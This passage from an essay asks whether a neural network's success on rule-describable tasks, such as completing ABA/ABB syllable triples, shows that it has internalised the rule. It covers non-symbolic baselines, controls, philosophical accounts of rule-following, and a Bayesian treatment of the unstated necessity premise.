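# Task success and rule internalisation: the missing premise and the baselines it needs

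## Rules, regularities and trained networks

A neural network is a computer program that learns a skill from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that someone wrote for the task. Researchers often test these networks on tasks with a short description, such as copying the input, reversing it or continuing a pattern. A high score on such a task does not by itself show that the network has learned the rule, because there is usually more than one way to get the answers right, and some of those ways involve no rule at all.

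A small task illustrates the difficulty. Someone hears the syllables *ga ti ga*, then *de ko*, and has to complete the second triple in the same way. The right answer is *de*, because the first triple follows the pattern ABA. If the first triple had been *ga ti ti*, which follows ABB, the answer would have been *ko*. The syllables come from an experiment with seven-month-old infants, and *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema) reprints all the stimuli. Researchers have since tested neural networks on versions of the task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, an open language model, two complete triples of randomly chosen words and the beginning of a third, which it completed correctly 95% of the time. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms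 in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained much smaller networks from scratch on a version with only one complete triple, so the network receives five items and has to predict the sixth.

The problems share a regularity, which here means a pattern in inputs and outputs, whatever produces it. A rule is a general statement of a regularity that mentions no particular input. Alhama and Zuidema write the rules for these patterns as relations between positions. If the three positions in a triple are X, Y and Z, ABA requires that X equal Z, and ABB that Y equal Z. Neither rule mentions a particular syllable. In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) give a smaller example. "Map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*" refers to specific inputs, while "map any input to itself" does not. This difference remains even for a system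 that can recognise only *a* and *b*, although the two mappings would then give the same answers. Behaviour is rule-describable if it fits a rule, whether or not the rule helps produce it.

### Four ways to complete a triple

Suppose a learner has met four problems, all ending in *de ko*. The answer was *de* after *ga ti ga* and *li na li*, and *ko* after *ga ti ti* and *li na na*. The rule covers all four, but the learner could also have answered them correctly without it.

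It could keep a lookup table of the four triples and their answers. It would have no answer for any triple outside the table.

It could work as an exemplar model, which stores examples and answers a new case by its similarity to them. Suppose two triples score one point for each position where they have the same syllable, and half a point where the syllables differ only in the voicing of the consonant, as in *ga* and *ka* or *ti* and *di*. The new case then gets the answer of the stored case with the highest score.

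The learner could instead rely on item statistics, meaning which syllables tend to fill which place. In the four examples, *ga* and *li* appear only as A, and *ti* and *na* only as B. The learner can therefore answer *de* when the last syllable is *ga* or *li*, and *ko* when it is *ti* or *na*, without comparing syllables. Such a cue is a shortcut because it gives the same answers as the rule on some inputs and different answers on others.

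All three are non-symbolic solutions, meaning that they do the task without using the rule. The answers are below, with a dash where a method has no answer and can only guess.

| Example triple | What is new about it | Rule | Lookup table | Exemplar model | Item statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ga ti ga | nothing | de | de | de | de |
| li na na | nothing | ko | ko | ko | ko |
| ga na ga | familiar syllables, new combination | de | – | de | de |
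| ka di ka | syllables that sound like familiar ones | de | – | de | – |
| wo fe wo | syllables unlike the familiar ones | de | – | – | – |
| ti ga ti | familiar syllables in swapped places | de | – | ko | ko |

The four methods can't be told apart on familiar triples, and testing a new combination separates only the lookup table from the others. The exemplar model gets *ka di ka* right because that triple scores one and a half points when compared with *ga ti ga* and only one when compared with *ga ti ti*. It gets *ti ga ti* wrong because the only syllable this triple has in the same position as any stored case is the final *ti* of *ga ti ti*. Item statistics give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

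Real networks do learn solutions like these. When Li and Webb trained a network on only 200 distinct problems, it answered those correctly and failed on new ones, much as a lookup table would. In another experiment, they trained networks on problems in which every item appeared only as A or only as B. The networks then scored close to 100% on new problems built the same way. But those with a vocabulary of 100 items failed when Li and Webb swapped the roles (the last row of the table). Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed the swapped test as well, although they could have learned the same shortcut.

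It matters which solution a model has because the solutions lead to different behaviour on new inputs. If a network compares the syllables, it should handle *wo fe wo* and syllables from a language absent from its training data. If it relies on the last syllable, it should give a predictable wrong answer on *ti ga ti*. A score of 100% on familiar triples alone gives no grounds for either prediction.

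### Training, testing and generalisation

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a neural network as a collection of small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and puts out a single number. During training, the network produces an answer to an example from the training data. A learning procedure compares this answer with the correct one and shifts the weights slightly so that the correct answer becomes more likely next time. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should reach its answers, so any weights that produce the correct answers will do.

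Training data therefore never single out one solution. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, illustrate this with learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must guess another valid string. One learner proposes "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line. Another proposes "3,4 -> 3", reasoning that valid strings probably reuse the characters of the original. Both guesses fit the example. Which one a learner makes depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever inclines it towards some solutions over others before the data have settled the matter.

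A large language model is trained mostly to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It can then perform a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Llama3-70B was given the ABA task in this way. Li and Webb's small networks also had to infer the pattern from an example in each prompt, but they had been trained on that task, using millions of problems in most of the experiments. Researchers who built the training data can say which alternative solutions, or shortcuts, it allowed, but those who prompt a finished language model often cannot.

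Researchers test a network on held-out data to find out whether it has learned more than a record of its training data. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, describe the usual practice of splitting a dataset at random into a training set and a test set and treating the test score as an estimate of how the network will do on new data. They consider this too lenient for judging whether a network has a fully general solution, because if the test problems use the same vocabulary as the training problems, the network may succeed by using memorised pieces of the training set. Their own test problems shared no item with the training problems.

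A network generalises within the training distribution when it succeeds on new inputs drawn the same way as its training inputs. If the four training triples above were a random draw from all the ABA and ABB triples with *ga* or *li* as A and *ti* or *na* as B, then *ga na ga* would be another draw from the same distribution. Success on *wo fe wo* or *ti ga ti* would be generalisation beyond the distribution. Networks can generalise very well within the distribution and still fail badly beyond it. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) describes a case that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in 2001, in which a network learned to handle equality between even numbers written in binary but could not extend it to odd ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the network never saw a 1 in the last place during training.

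### Tokens, embeddings and attention

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. An embedding can be pictured as a point in space, with similar tokens close together. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, *sweet* lies closer to *honey* and *candy* than to *soup*. The network learns these distances during training, and they let it treat a token that was rare in its training data much as it treats that token's neighbours.

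This bears on the fourth row of the table. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues point out that a network can respond in the same way to many different tokens because their embeddings are alike, and this can look like a rule that ignores which tokens they are. A test with an entirely new vocabulary rules out lookup tables and the simplest form of item statistics. It rules out similarity only if the new items are also far from the old ones in the network's embedding space, which is harder to check than whether a word appeared in a list.

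Some ways of coding items don't represent similarity between them. In a one-hot code, each item has its own position in a list of numbers, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else, so all items are equally far apart. A new item therefore activates a position whose weights training has never usefully adjusted. Geiger and colleagues argue mathematically that codes of this kind limit what a network can do with unseen items, and they attribute networks' early failures on equality tasks to these codes. With random or pretrained embeddings, their networks learned to produce ABA sequences from items absent from training, although they had no built-in operation for comparing symbols.

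Most current language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a text through a stack of layers and revise each token's list of numbers at every layer in the light of the tokens before it. The parts that look back are the attention heads. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use to introduce the idea in an earlier draft of their textbook, the output of a head at position $i$ is

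$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the list of numbers at position $j$ and the shares $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. The more closely $x_j$ resembles $x_i$, the larger its share. Working heads first transform the lists, each in its own way, so that different heads can look for different things. One can see why such a device might suit the ABA task, since a head that looks for earlier copies of the current token will link the third item of *ga ti ga* to the first and the third item of *ga ti ti* to the second. Yang and colleagues found heads in Llama3-70B that attend in just this pattern.

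### Chance, baselines and controls

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% in the toy task because there are two possible answers. For a network that can output any of 10,000 tokens, the sensible figure is still 50% rather than one in 10,000, because a network that had learned only to repeat one of the last two items, chosen at random, would already be right half the time. Scores between chance and perfection are easy to misread. A lookup table that contains half of the test triples and guesses on the rest scores 75% without having generalised. Scores far below chance are also informative. On triples with swapped places, guessing gets half the answers right, while the exemplar model and item statistics get none, so a network that also gets none is probably following a cue that predicts the wrong answer.

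A baseline is the score a simpler method achieves on the same test, and chance is the weakest example. For questions about rules, the useful baseline is a non-symbolic one, the score of a system known, or built, not to have the rule. Item statistics reach 100% on new combinations of familiar syllables, so a network's 100% on those triples is no evidence that it uses the rule rather than the shortcut. All three non-symbolic methods in the table fall to 50% on triples such as *wo fe wo*, so a perfect score on those would at least be evidence that the network isn't using one of these methods.

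A control is a comparison condition that differs from the one of interest only in the factor under study. To test whether Llama3-70B needs certain attention heads for the ABA task, Yang and colleagues switched off increasing numbers of them, and the probability that the model gave to the correct answer soon fell to zero. Damage to any part of the network might have had the same effect, so as a control they repeated the procedure with heads from the same layers that had seemed least involved. They had to switch off almost all the heads in the model before it lost the correct answer.

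When the factor under study is the rule itself, a negative control is a case in which the rule is absent, and it shows how much success occurs anyway. The lookup table could serve as one. A positive control is a case in which the rule is known to be present, and it shows how a system with the rule performs on the test. A few lines of code that compare the third syllable with the other two would be enough. If that program scored only 70%, the test problems or the marking would be at fault, and a network's 70% on the same test would not be evidence that it lacked the rule.

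## What it means for a model to have internalised a rule

To say that a model has internalised a rule is to make a claim about how it produces its answers. A rule can describe a system's behaviour exactly even if the system doesn't contain the rule. In the standard example, Newton's laws predict the orbits of the planets, but a planet contains no statement of those laws from which it works out its path. In *Understanding "Rules"*, the psychologists Hahn and Chater (1998) distinguish such merely rule-describable behaviour from rule-guided behaviour, which a system produces by using the rule.

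### Behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour that a rule guides

The same action can be guided by a rule in one case and merely described by it in another. Hahn and Chater imagine two drivers who stop at a red light. One stops because the traffic regulations require it. The other has never heard of the regulations and stops because the colour is pretty. The rule "If the light is red, stop" describes both drivers, and an observer at the junction would see no difference between them. But if the law changed to require stopping at blue, only the driver who knew the law would have a reason to change. And only the driver who likes the colour might also stop for a red shop sign.

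People often say that a child has mastered the rules of English when they mean only that the child speaks correctly. Hahn and Chater call this the weak sense of having a rule. It describes a regularity in behaviour and leaves open what goes on in the child's head. In the strong sense, having a rule means having a mental representation of it that helps cause the behaviour and whose format differs from that of, say, a stored example. Disputes over whether people or networks learn rules concern the strong sense.

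A rule-based explanation comes easily to mind for any regularity, which makes it easy to slide from the weak sense to the strong one, but this ease is not evidence that the explanation is right. For example, most English verbs form the past tense with *-ed*, and speakers may have an internal instruction to add it. But irregular verbs also come in families, such as *sing* and *ring*, which can serve as a pattern for an invented verb like *spling*. A program could inflect every new verb, regular or irregular, in the same way as the known verb that sounds most like it. Hahn and Chater point out that this nearest-neighbour method, the simplest kind of exemplar model, might do as well as a set of rules, because verbs that sound alike tend to share the regularity anyway. The rule-based explanation may still be right.

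Jeffrey Elman and colleagues argued in a 1996 book that networks must have rules, since networks approximate functions and functions are rules. They added that because a network's weights plainly cause its behaviour, asking whether a rule causes it is not very interesting. Hahn and Chater reply that, by this reasoning, the planets have the law of gravitation too. The weights do cause the behaviour, but whether they do so through a representation of the rule is an open question.

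### What would count as guidance

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. A rule fits behaviour if it describes it accurately, and guides behaviour only if it is also one of the causes. Quine imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, both of which allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Both grammars fit all the boys at the two schools, but each guides only the boys who were taught it. Quine held that a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it, so neither grammar guides native speakers of English, though both fit them.

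Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers follow grammatical rules implicitly, so that one of two grammars allowing the same sentences could be right and the other wrong. Quine did not rule this out but asked what evidence could show which grammar was right. Speakers' judgements about which sentences are acceptable can't show this, because both grammars allow the same sentences. The evidence would have to come from something else that speakers are disposed to do, such as accepting certain transformations of a sentence and rejecting others.

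The syllable task raises the same problem. Suppose one network answers *de* if the last syllable equals the first, and otherwise *ko*, while another answers *ko* if the last syllable equals the middle one, and otherwise *de*. They agree on every ABA and ABB triple. They disagree on *ga ti wo*, where the network that checks the first syllable answers *ko* and the network that checks the middle one answers *de*. A test outside the original task can therefore tell these rules apart. If two rules agreed on every possible input, only the inner workings of the networks could differ. (Saul Kripke later pressed a more radical doubt, with an invented operation called "quus", about whether any facts settle which rule someone follows.)

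Quine's demand that the follower be able to state the rule suits networks badly. Li and Webb's small networks output only the items of their task, so they could not state a rule whatever they contained, and a large language model may be able to state a rule that plays no part in its answers. Quine's demand that the rule cause the behaviour is more useful. It was also at issue in the debate over Chomsky's *Rules and representations* (1980), which proposed to study human intelligence through mental structures understood as systems of rules and representations. The philosopher John Searle replied in a commentary published with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. According to Hahn and Chater, he objected that the laws of natural science need only describe and explain, whereas a rule that explains human behaviour must have a content that helps to produce it.

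Hahn and Chater agree with Searle that rule-following requires a cause, but they think he was wrong to locate it in the rule's content. The content is just the regularity, and a nearest-neighbour program exploits the regularity too. They argue that the cause must be a statement of the rule, represented inside the system. To decide whether it is, they borrow loosely from Chomsky's later work: one may hold that someone follows a rule if the best available theory of how that person produces the behaviour includes a representation of the rule. Any evidence may bear on which theory is best, including how fast the learner improves, which cases it finds hard and how well it copes with errors in the examples. They complain that Chomsky went from a grammar that describes sentences to a grammar in the speaker's head without showing much interest in such evidence. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports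 a general consensus that Chomsky met Quine's challenge, and argues against it.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues apply Gilbert Ryle's 1949 distinction between knowing how and knowing that to the claim that BERT, an early transformer language model, has "logical reasoning knowledge". The claim is harmless if it means that BERT knows how to do tasks that people would describe as logical reasoning. If it means that BERT knows that certain logical rules hold, it needs the further premise that BERT could not have done the tasks any other way.

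### One cause behind many answers

Quine's standard leaves a wide gap between fitting a rule and being able to state it. The philosopher Gareth Evans explored this gap with a tiny language of a hundred sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. One speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Another might have learned the twenty words, and so use the same knowledge of the name *a* to understand all ten sentences that contain it. Both speakers understand the same sentences. But if the speaker who learned the words finds out that *a* names somebody else, their understanding of all ten sentences changes at once, whereas the other speaker has to relearn each sentence separately.

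Martin Davies built an account of tacit knowledge on this idea. When several inputs and their answers share a pattern, Davies asks whether one mechanism is a common cause of all those answers. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025), Budding applies the account to language models, using the example of a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network has memorised each sentence separately, altering the process behind one sentence will change only that answer. If a single component is used for all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, altering it will change all of those answers and none about the Brandenburg Gate. Budding offers this as a reply to Quine, since an intervention can distinguish two systems that behave identically.

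Davies also required that inputs with the same meaning share a property that activates the common mechanism. He doubted that networks meet this condition, because a network's pattern of activity for *coffee* differs somewhat between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the condition, requiring only that the network place inputs with similar meanings close together in its embedding space. As evidence that some language models meet this weaker condition, Budding cites Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a model's weights so that it gave the Eiffel Tower's location as another city. The change carried over to most paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about equally well, which makes it doubtful that the method had located the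 common mechanism.

Even if it had, that would not mean the model had internalised a rule in the sense needed here. The Eiffel Tower's location in Paris is a fact about one particular thing, although Budding counts representations of such facts as semantic rules. A network might also meet the relaxed condition by using one mechanism for *ka di ka* and *ga ti ga* merely because their embeddings are close. For the ABA rule, the common mechanism has to respond to the match between the first and third syllables, whatever those syllables are.

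### Seven criteria for a symbolic system

Researchers in language processing often ask instead whether a network is "symbolic". Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues found that these researchers rarely define the word and that their criteria conflict. The table lists the seven criteria Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues reviewed, with their assessment of each.

| Criterion | What it requires | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
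| Human-readability | People can interpret the representations | Some features of associative networks are readable too, and a symbolic computation may be beyond human comprehension |
| Manual programming | A person wrote the rules | The origin of a computation does not determine what kind of computation it is |
| Semantics | The symbols stand for something | A program can manipulate meaningless tokens |
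| Discreteness | The units are separate rather than continuous | Perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, can be discrete, and symbolic computation can be analog |
| Symbolic mathematics | The system handles expressions with variables | Variables in the input and output need not correspond to variables inside the model |
| Generalisation | The system succeeds beyond its training data | Associative processes can also generalise across some differences |
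| Memory and processor | A processor reads from and writes to a separate memory | A clear property of how the system is built |

They keep only the last of the seven requirements. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, meets it because it has a head that reads and rewrites symbols on a tape. They also require that the rules not mention any particular input.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues acknowledge that a system can meet one requirement without the other, but they also see a connection. The cognitive scientists Gallistel and King had argued that the information in a neural network is so entangled that no part of it can serve as a separate memory. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues reason that if everything in a system is entangled, the rule will be entangled with information about particular inputs too, and that a rule independent of its inputs therefore needs a place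 of its own. They leave open whether networks can have such rules, because training might produce the necessary division.

The memory could also lie outside the network. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that a transformer may act as the processor in a larger system whose memory is the text it reads and writes. Suppose a language model writes "the third item repeats the first" in its working, then reads the sentence back before it answers. If the sentence affects the answer, the rule guides the system made up of the model and its text, even if the weights do not contain it. Anyone who claims that a rule guided an answer therefore has to say whether they mean the network alone or the network together with its text.

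### The level of description

Anyone who claims that a model has internalised a rule also has to say at what level they are describing the model. A production system, which is a program made of if-then rules, can carry out any computation that a computer can, so, as Hahn and Chater note, anyone can rewrite any computation as a system of rules. Their example is the nearest-neighbour program for past tenses. In the syllable task, one of its rules might be "if no other stored triple scores higher than this one, give this one's answer". This rule is general and refers to no particular syllable. Yet with the four stored triples from earlier, the program still gets *ti ga ti* wrong, because the rule concerns scores rather than which positions match.

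The same trick can be used with neural networks. The software that runs a network executes instructions such as "multiply this number by that weight and add the result", even when the network has merely memorised its training problems. If those instructions counted, every network would be rule-based, whether or not it had learned the ABA rule. Evidence from the lower level can't show that rules are absent either, because a system can be a neural network at one level and a rule system at the next. Touretzky and Hinton, for example, built a production system out of network units in 1988.

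One can also turn rules into similarity. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, take a rule $R$ and define the distance between two inputs as

$$D(x,y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R(x) = R(y) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this measure, *ga ti ga* is as close as possible to *wo fe wo*, so a system that follows the ABA rule appears to rely on similarity. They reject the measure because similarity should come in degrees and depend on the properties two things share. It is also hard to see how a system could compute this distance without first applying the rule.

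Their own account distinguishes rules from similarity by how a system uses what it has stored. It uses a rule when it checks whether a new case strictly meets a condition more abstract than the case. It uses similarity when it compares the new case with something equally specific, and the match may be partial. The same stored information can be used either way. From "monkeys like bananas" one can infer by rule that a particular monkey likes bananas, or guess by similarity that gorillas do. Finding an abstract representation inside a network therefore does not show that the network uses a rule.

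For the syllable task, the relevant level is the one at which the system operates on syllables, their positions and the relations between them. An account of the weights belongs to this level only if it explains what the weights do with these syllables, positions and relations.

### Three hard cases

A lookup table with an entry for every input would never make a mistake. With 10,000 syllables and the second pair always *de ko*, it would need about 200 million entries to cover the ABA and ABB triples. It would even have a memory separate from its processor. But it would lack the rule, because each entry refers to a particular triple and is used for only one answer.

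A table of this kind can be much shorter without becoming a rule. One entry might give the answer *de* for every triple that begins and ends with *ga*, whatever the middle syllable. With 10,000 such entries for ABA and 10,000 for ABB, the table covers the same 200 million triples. Each entry is now a common cause of 9,999 answers, but it is still specific to one syllable. A program that compares positions needs one instruction for each pattern, and changing one instruction alters about 100 million answers. Having a common cause is therefore a matter of degree, and one has to say which answers share the cause. Hahn and Chater likewise treat a short formula such as *x* = 2*y* and an infinite table of random pairs as the ends of a continuum.

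The nearest-neighbour program written as if-then rules has a general rule, which is to copy the answer of the most similar stored case, but this is a different rule from ABA. The program would still lack the ABA rule even if its stored triples covered the test well enough for a perfect score. Anyone who claims that a system has internalised a rule must therefore specify which rule.

The remaining case is a system that obeys a rule only for words it knows. As with the *a* and *b* of Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues, a limited vocabulary doesn't make the rule itself specific to those words. If the program that compares positions rejects any syllable outside its vocabulary, it fails on *wo fe wo*, and so does the list of 20,000 entries. Once someone adds *wo* and *fe* to the vocabulary of both, the program can handle the new triple at once, while the list still needs new entries for each syllable.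 A network's failure on unfamiliar words is therefore weak evidence against a rule if the network could not recognise those words.

### The working definition

From here on, an internalised rule means a rule that a system represents in a form that doesn't depend on particular inputs, and that causes the system's answers. A lookup table doesn't contain an internalised rule, because its entries depend on particular inputs. A rule that a language model can recite but doesn't use isn't internalised either, because it doesn't cause the model's answers.

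The word "represented" needs a standard of its own. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that are jointly enough for an internal state $R$ to represent a feature $z$. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable the system to behave in a way that is related to the feature and holds up under small changes in the circumstances. Finally, the state must be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. The amount of information is

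$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

where $H(z)$ measures the uncertainty about the feature and $H(z \mid R)$ the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the state. If $z$ is the pattern of a triple and the two patterns are equally common, $H(z)$ is one bit, and a state that always differs between ABA and ABB carries all of it. But the three input syllables taken together carry the whole bit too, before the network has processed anything. Information is cheap, and the conditions on use and causation do most of the work.

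The definition leaves open whether a built-in procedure can count as a representation of a rule. In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater say it cannot. A program may be built so that it always infers *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", but they say it does not follow that principle as a rule unless it contains a statement of it. They likewise held that the standard networks of the 1990s used neither rules nor similarity, because activity flows through the weights and nothing compares the input with a stored rule or example. Davies's test is more permissive. A circuit wired to compare the last syllable with the first contains no statement of the rule, but it would pass his test if its inputs met his other conditions, because one mechanism produces all its answers. Researchers can look for a common cause by experiment, but it is much less clear what experiment would show that the cause is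 also a statement of the rule.

The definition also sets no minimum share of a model's answers that the rule must cause. A network could compare syllables on some triples and rely on a shortcut for the rest, and any percentage chosen as the threshold for having the rule would be arbitrary.

A network might contain a state that represents a triple as ABA, and altering that state might make the network answer as if the triple were ABB. The state would then help cause the answer, but the alteration alone would not show that the network had internalised the rule, because it could still have recognised the pattern from a memorised list of syllables.

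## The argument from task success and the premise it leaves out

Many claims that a model has internalised a rule rest on its test scores alone. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues set out the argument behind such claims as three premises and a conclusion:

- P1: Rule R describes task T.
- P2: Model M succeeds in T.
- P3: M would fail in T without internalising R.
- Conclusion: M has internalised R.

People who use the argument seldom state P3, the necessity premise. P3 makes the argument valid, because it implies that M would have failed if it had not internalised R, and M succeeded. Without P3, the conclusion doesn't follow, and the lookup table of four syllable triples is a counterexample. The table answers all four triples correctly, and the ABA and ABB rules describe its task, but it contains neither rule.

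P1 does little more than specify the rule under discussion, and several rules may fit the same success. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat. If the network uses only the pupils, P1 and P2 are still true for the rule about ears, and only P3 is false.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues complain that researchers have treated success on tasks that rules can describe as direct evidence that a model has internalised those rules, and failure as direct evidence that it hasn't, without knowing how well the model could have done with no rule.

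### What BERT was said to know

Their example comes from Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020), who write in *Natural Language Inference in Context* that earlier work had shown that BERT contains some syntactic, semantic, commonsense and logical reasoning knowledge. The citation for logical reasoning is to Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, whose test presents facts and rules in words and asks whether a further statement is true or false. The laws of deduction describe the correct answers (P1), and a network that does well on the test satisfies P2. But the network might have reached its answers from regularities in how the true and false statements are worded, so P1 and P2 establish only know-how.

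The sentence is a passing remark in a description of the models being compared, and Liu and colleagues don't rely on it. BERT did poorly in their own experiments. They assembled 8,325 problems from verbal reasoning tests of the kind used in police recruitment, each with three possible answers. Two sizes of BERT got 47% and 51% right, against 87% for people. If "knowledge" means know-how, the claim and the results don't conflict, since BERT was able to do one test and not the other. If it means knowledge of logical laws, deciding whether the poor score counts against the claim requires a further premise about how a system that knew the laws would have scored.

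### An argument from invented languages

A more recent argument from success to rule-following includes comparisons that partly replace P3. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several language models and asked for stories or translations, without showing examples of correct output. To refute the view that such models rely only on superficial patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, they designed languages in which those patterns favour wrong answers. In the hardest one, one digit stands for "cat" and another for "to be", and the correct translation shares no characters with the prompt.

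In one comparison, Zimmerman and colleagues tested whether models merely repeat odd material they have just read. They asked for an ordinary English story, for an ordinary story after a list of rare letter pairs, and for a story in a new language built from those pairs. The median share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's output was zero for the first prompt, 0.2% for the second and 57% for the third. Exposure to the list therefore can't explain the 57%, although they acknowledge that the prompts also differed in other respects.

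For the translations, they compared the models' output with random strings, as a chance baseline, and with an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from how often each token followed the same preceding text in a corpus. They tested the n-gram model on twelve prompts, some with part of the answer filled in, using eight large collections of training text. The most likely next token in any of the collections belonged to the rest of the answer for only one of the twelve prompts, and it was not the correct next token. Some of the language models, by contrast, occasionally produced the whole translation exactly.

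Instead of P3, Zimmerman and colleagues rely on the premise that a system using only superficial statistics would fail, which the comparisons support fairly well. It follows that the successful models used something more than superficial statistics. This is close to the researchers' own conclusion, that success supports an explanation in terms of abstract representations but doesn't identify how the model implements them. The claim that the models had internalised the rules of the new languages in a form independent of particular inputs would go further. An n-gram model has no embeddings, so its failure isn't evidence about a system that uses similarities between tokens. The rules were also in the prompt throughout, so the success shows at most that the model and its text together followed them. Zimmerman and colleagues themselves complain that many standard benchmarks don't establish that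 success requires the ability they are supposed to measure, which is the same gap that P3 would fill.

### What the necessity premise says about a particular model

P3 is a counterfactual about M with two natural readings. "M without the rule" might be a network of the same design that trained on the same data but learned a different solution, or it might be the finished network with the rule removed. P3 can be true on one reading and false on the other. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses networks trained on modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. Such a network may contain several algorithms for the task at once, and memorised answers can persist after it has formed a general method. Suppose a network normally uses a general rule but also holds memorised answers that could replace it on every test item.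 The network would still pass if the rule were removed, so P3 would be false on the second reading even though the network had internalised the rule. Refuting P3 therefore removes an argument for the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false.

P3 is weaker than the claim that the task needs the rule, meaning that no system could succeed without it. A single rule-free system that succeeds refutes the stronger claim but only weakens P3, because M may have been unable to work the way that system does. With 10,000 syllables, for example, a lookup table of 200 million entries solves every ABA and ABB problem, so the task does not need the rule. But a network with a million 16-bit weights can store only 16 million bits, too few for 200 million separate yes-or-no answers, so the table's success is no reason to think that this network managed without the rule.

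It would be just as hasty to conclude from the table's failure to fit that the network needed the rule. The list of 20,000 entries, with one entry per syllable for each pattern, gives the same answers and fits easily. A researcher who had considered only the big table would have overlooked this better rule-free system and taken P3 as proved. Testing on new syllables would exclude the short list as well, though not necessarily every other statistical solution. P3 concerns every rule-free method that M could have used, so the failure of one baseline doesn't prove it.

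A baseline's success counts against P3 only if the baseline lacks the rule, which is often uncertain when the baseline is another neural network. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) criticises claims about Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions by people in psychological experiments. Its developers took its accurate predictions of human choices as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues gave information about one of the tasks to five other language models without this training, and found that they could predict people's choices about as well as Centaur. The result shows that such accuracy doesn't require the special training, but it leaves open whether it requires human-like processing, because the comparison models are also large language models and might share any such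 processing that Centaur has. Da Pelo and colleagues deny that the comparison models process information as humans do, but they base this on a separate check of the models' structure against theories of cognition.

The same uncertainty affects a much older argument, that people must think with symbols because only a symbolic system could do what they do. Griffiths and colleagues observe that neural networks now produce the behaviours once used to support symbolic explanations of human thought, and they call for new kinds of evidence. Those behaviours alone no longer show that a mind works with symbols. But Griffiths and colleagues leave open the possibility that the networks implement a symbolic system themselves, in which case the networks' success wouldn't refute the claim that the tasks need symbols.

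### How far success should raise confidence

Researchers can rarely establish P3 outright, but they can ask how likely M's success would have been without the rule. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that M has internalised the rule, and $S$ its success on the test. Bayes' rule then says

$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\neg H \mid S)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \neg H)}$$

The fraction on the left is the odds that M has the rule given that it succeeded, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before we know whether it succeeded. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable success is with the rule than without it.

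Suppose someone starts with even odds that M has the rule and expects a model with the rule to succeed 95% of the time. If models without the rule would succeed 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and M's success raises confidence from 50% to 51%. If they would succeed only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19 and the same success raises confidence to 95%.

| Chance of success without the rule | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after success, starting from 50% | Confidence after success, starting from 10% |
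|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% | 17% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 83% | 35% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% | 68% |

If P3 held strictly, the chance in the first column would be zero and the conclusion would be certain. A non-symbolic baseline gives an estimate of the actual chance. Without one, anyone who infers the rule from M's success is in effect guessing that this chance is low.

"Success" here means reaching M's score on the whole test, so a baseline's chance of success differs from the share of items it gets right. On ABA and ABB triples, a guesser is right half the time, but its chance of getting twenty in a row is about one in a million. Even a short test can therefore make success by guessing very unlikely. Adding items of the same kind may not do this for a shortcut, which tends to work on all of them or on none. The learner that relies on item statistics gets every new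 combination of familiar syllables right, so adding another thousand leaves its chance of a perfect score at 100%. The baseline therefore has to take the same test as the model.

### When failure counts against a rule

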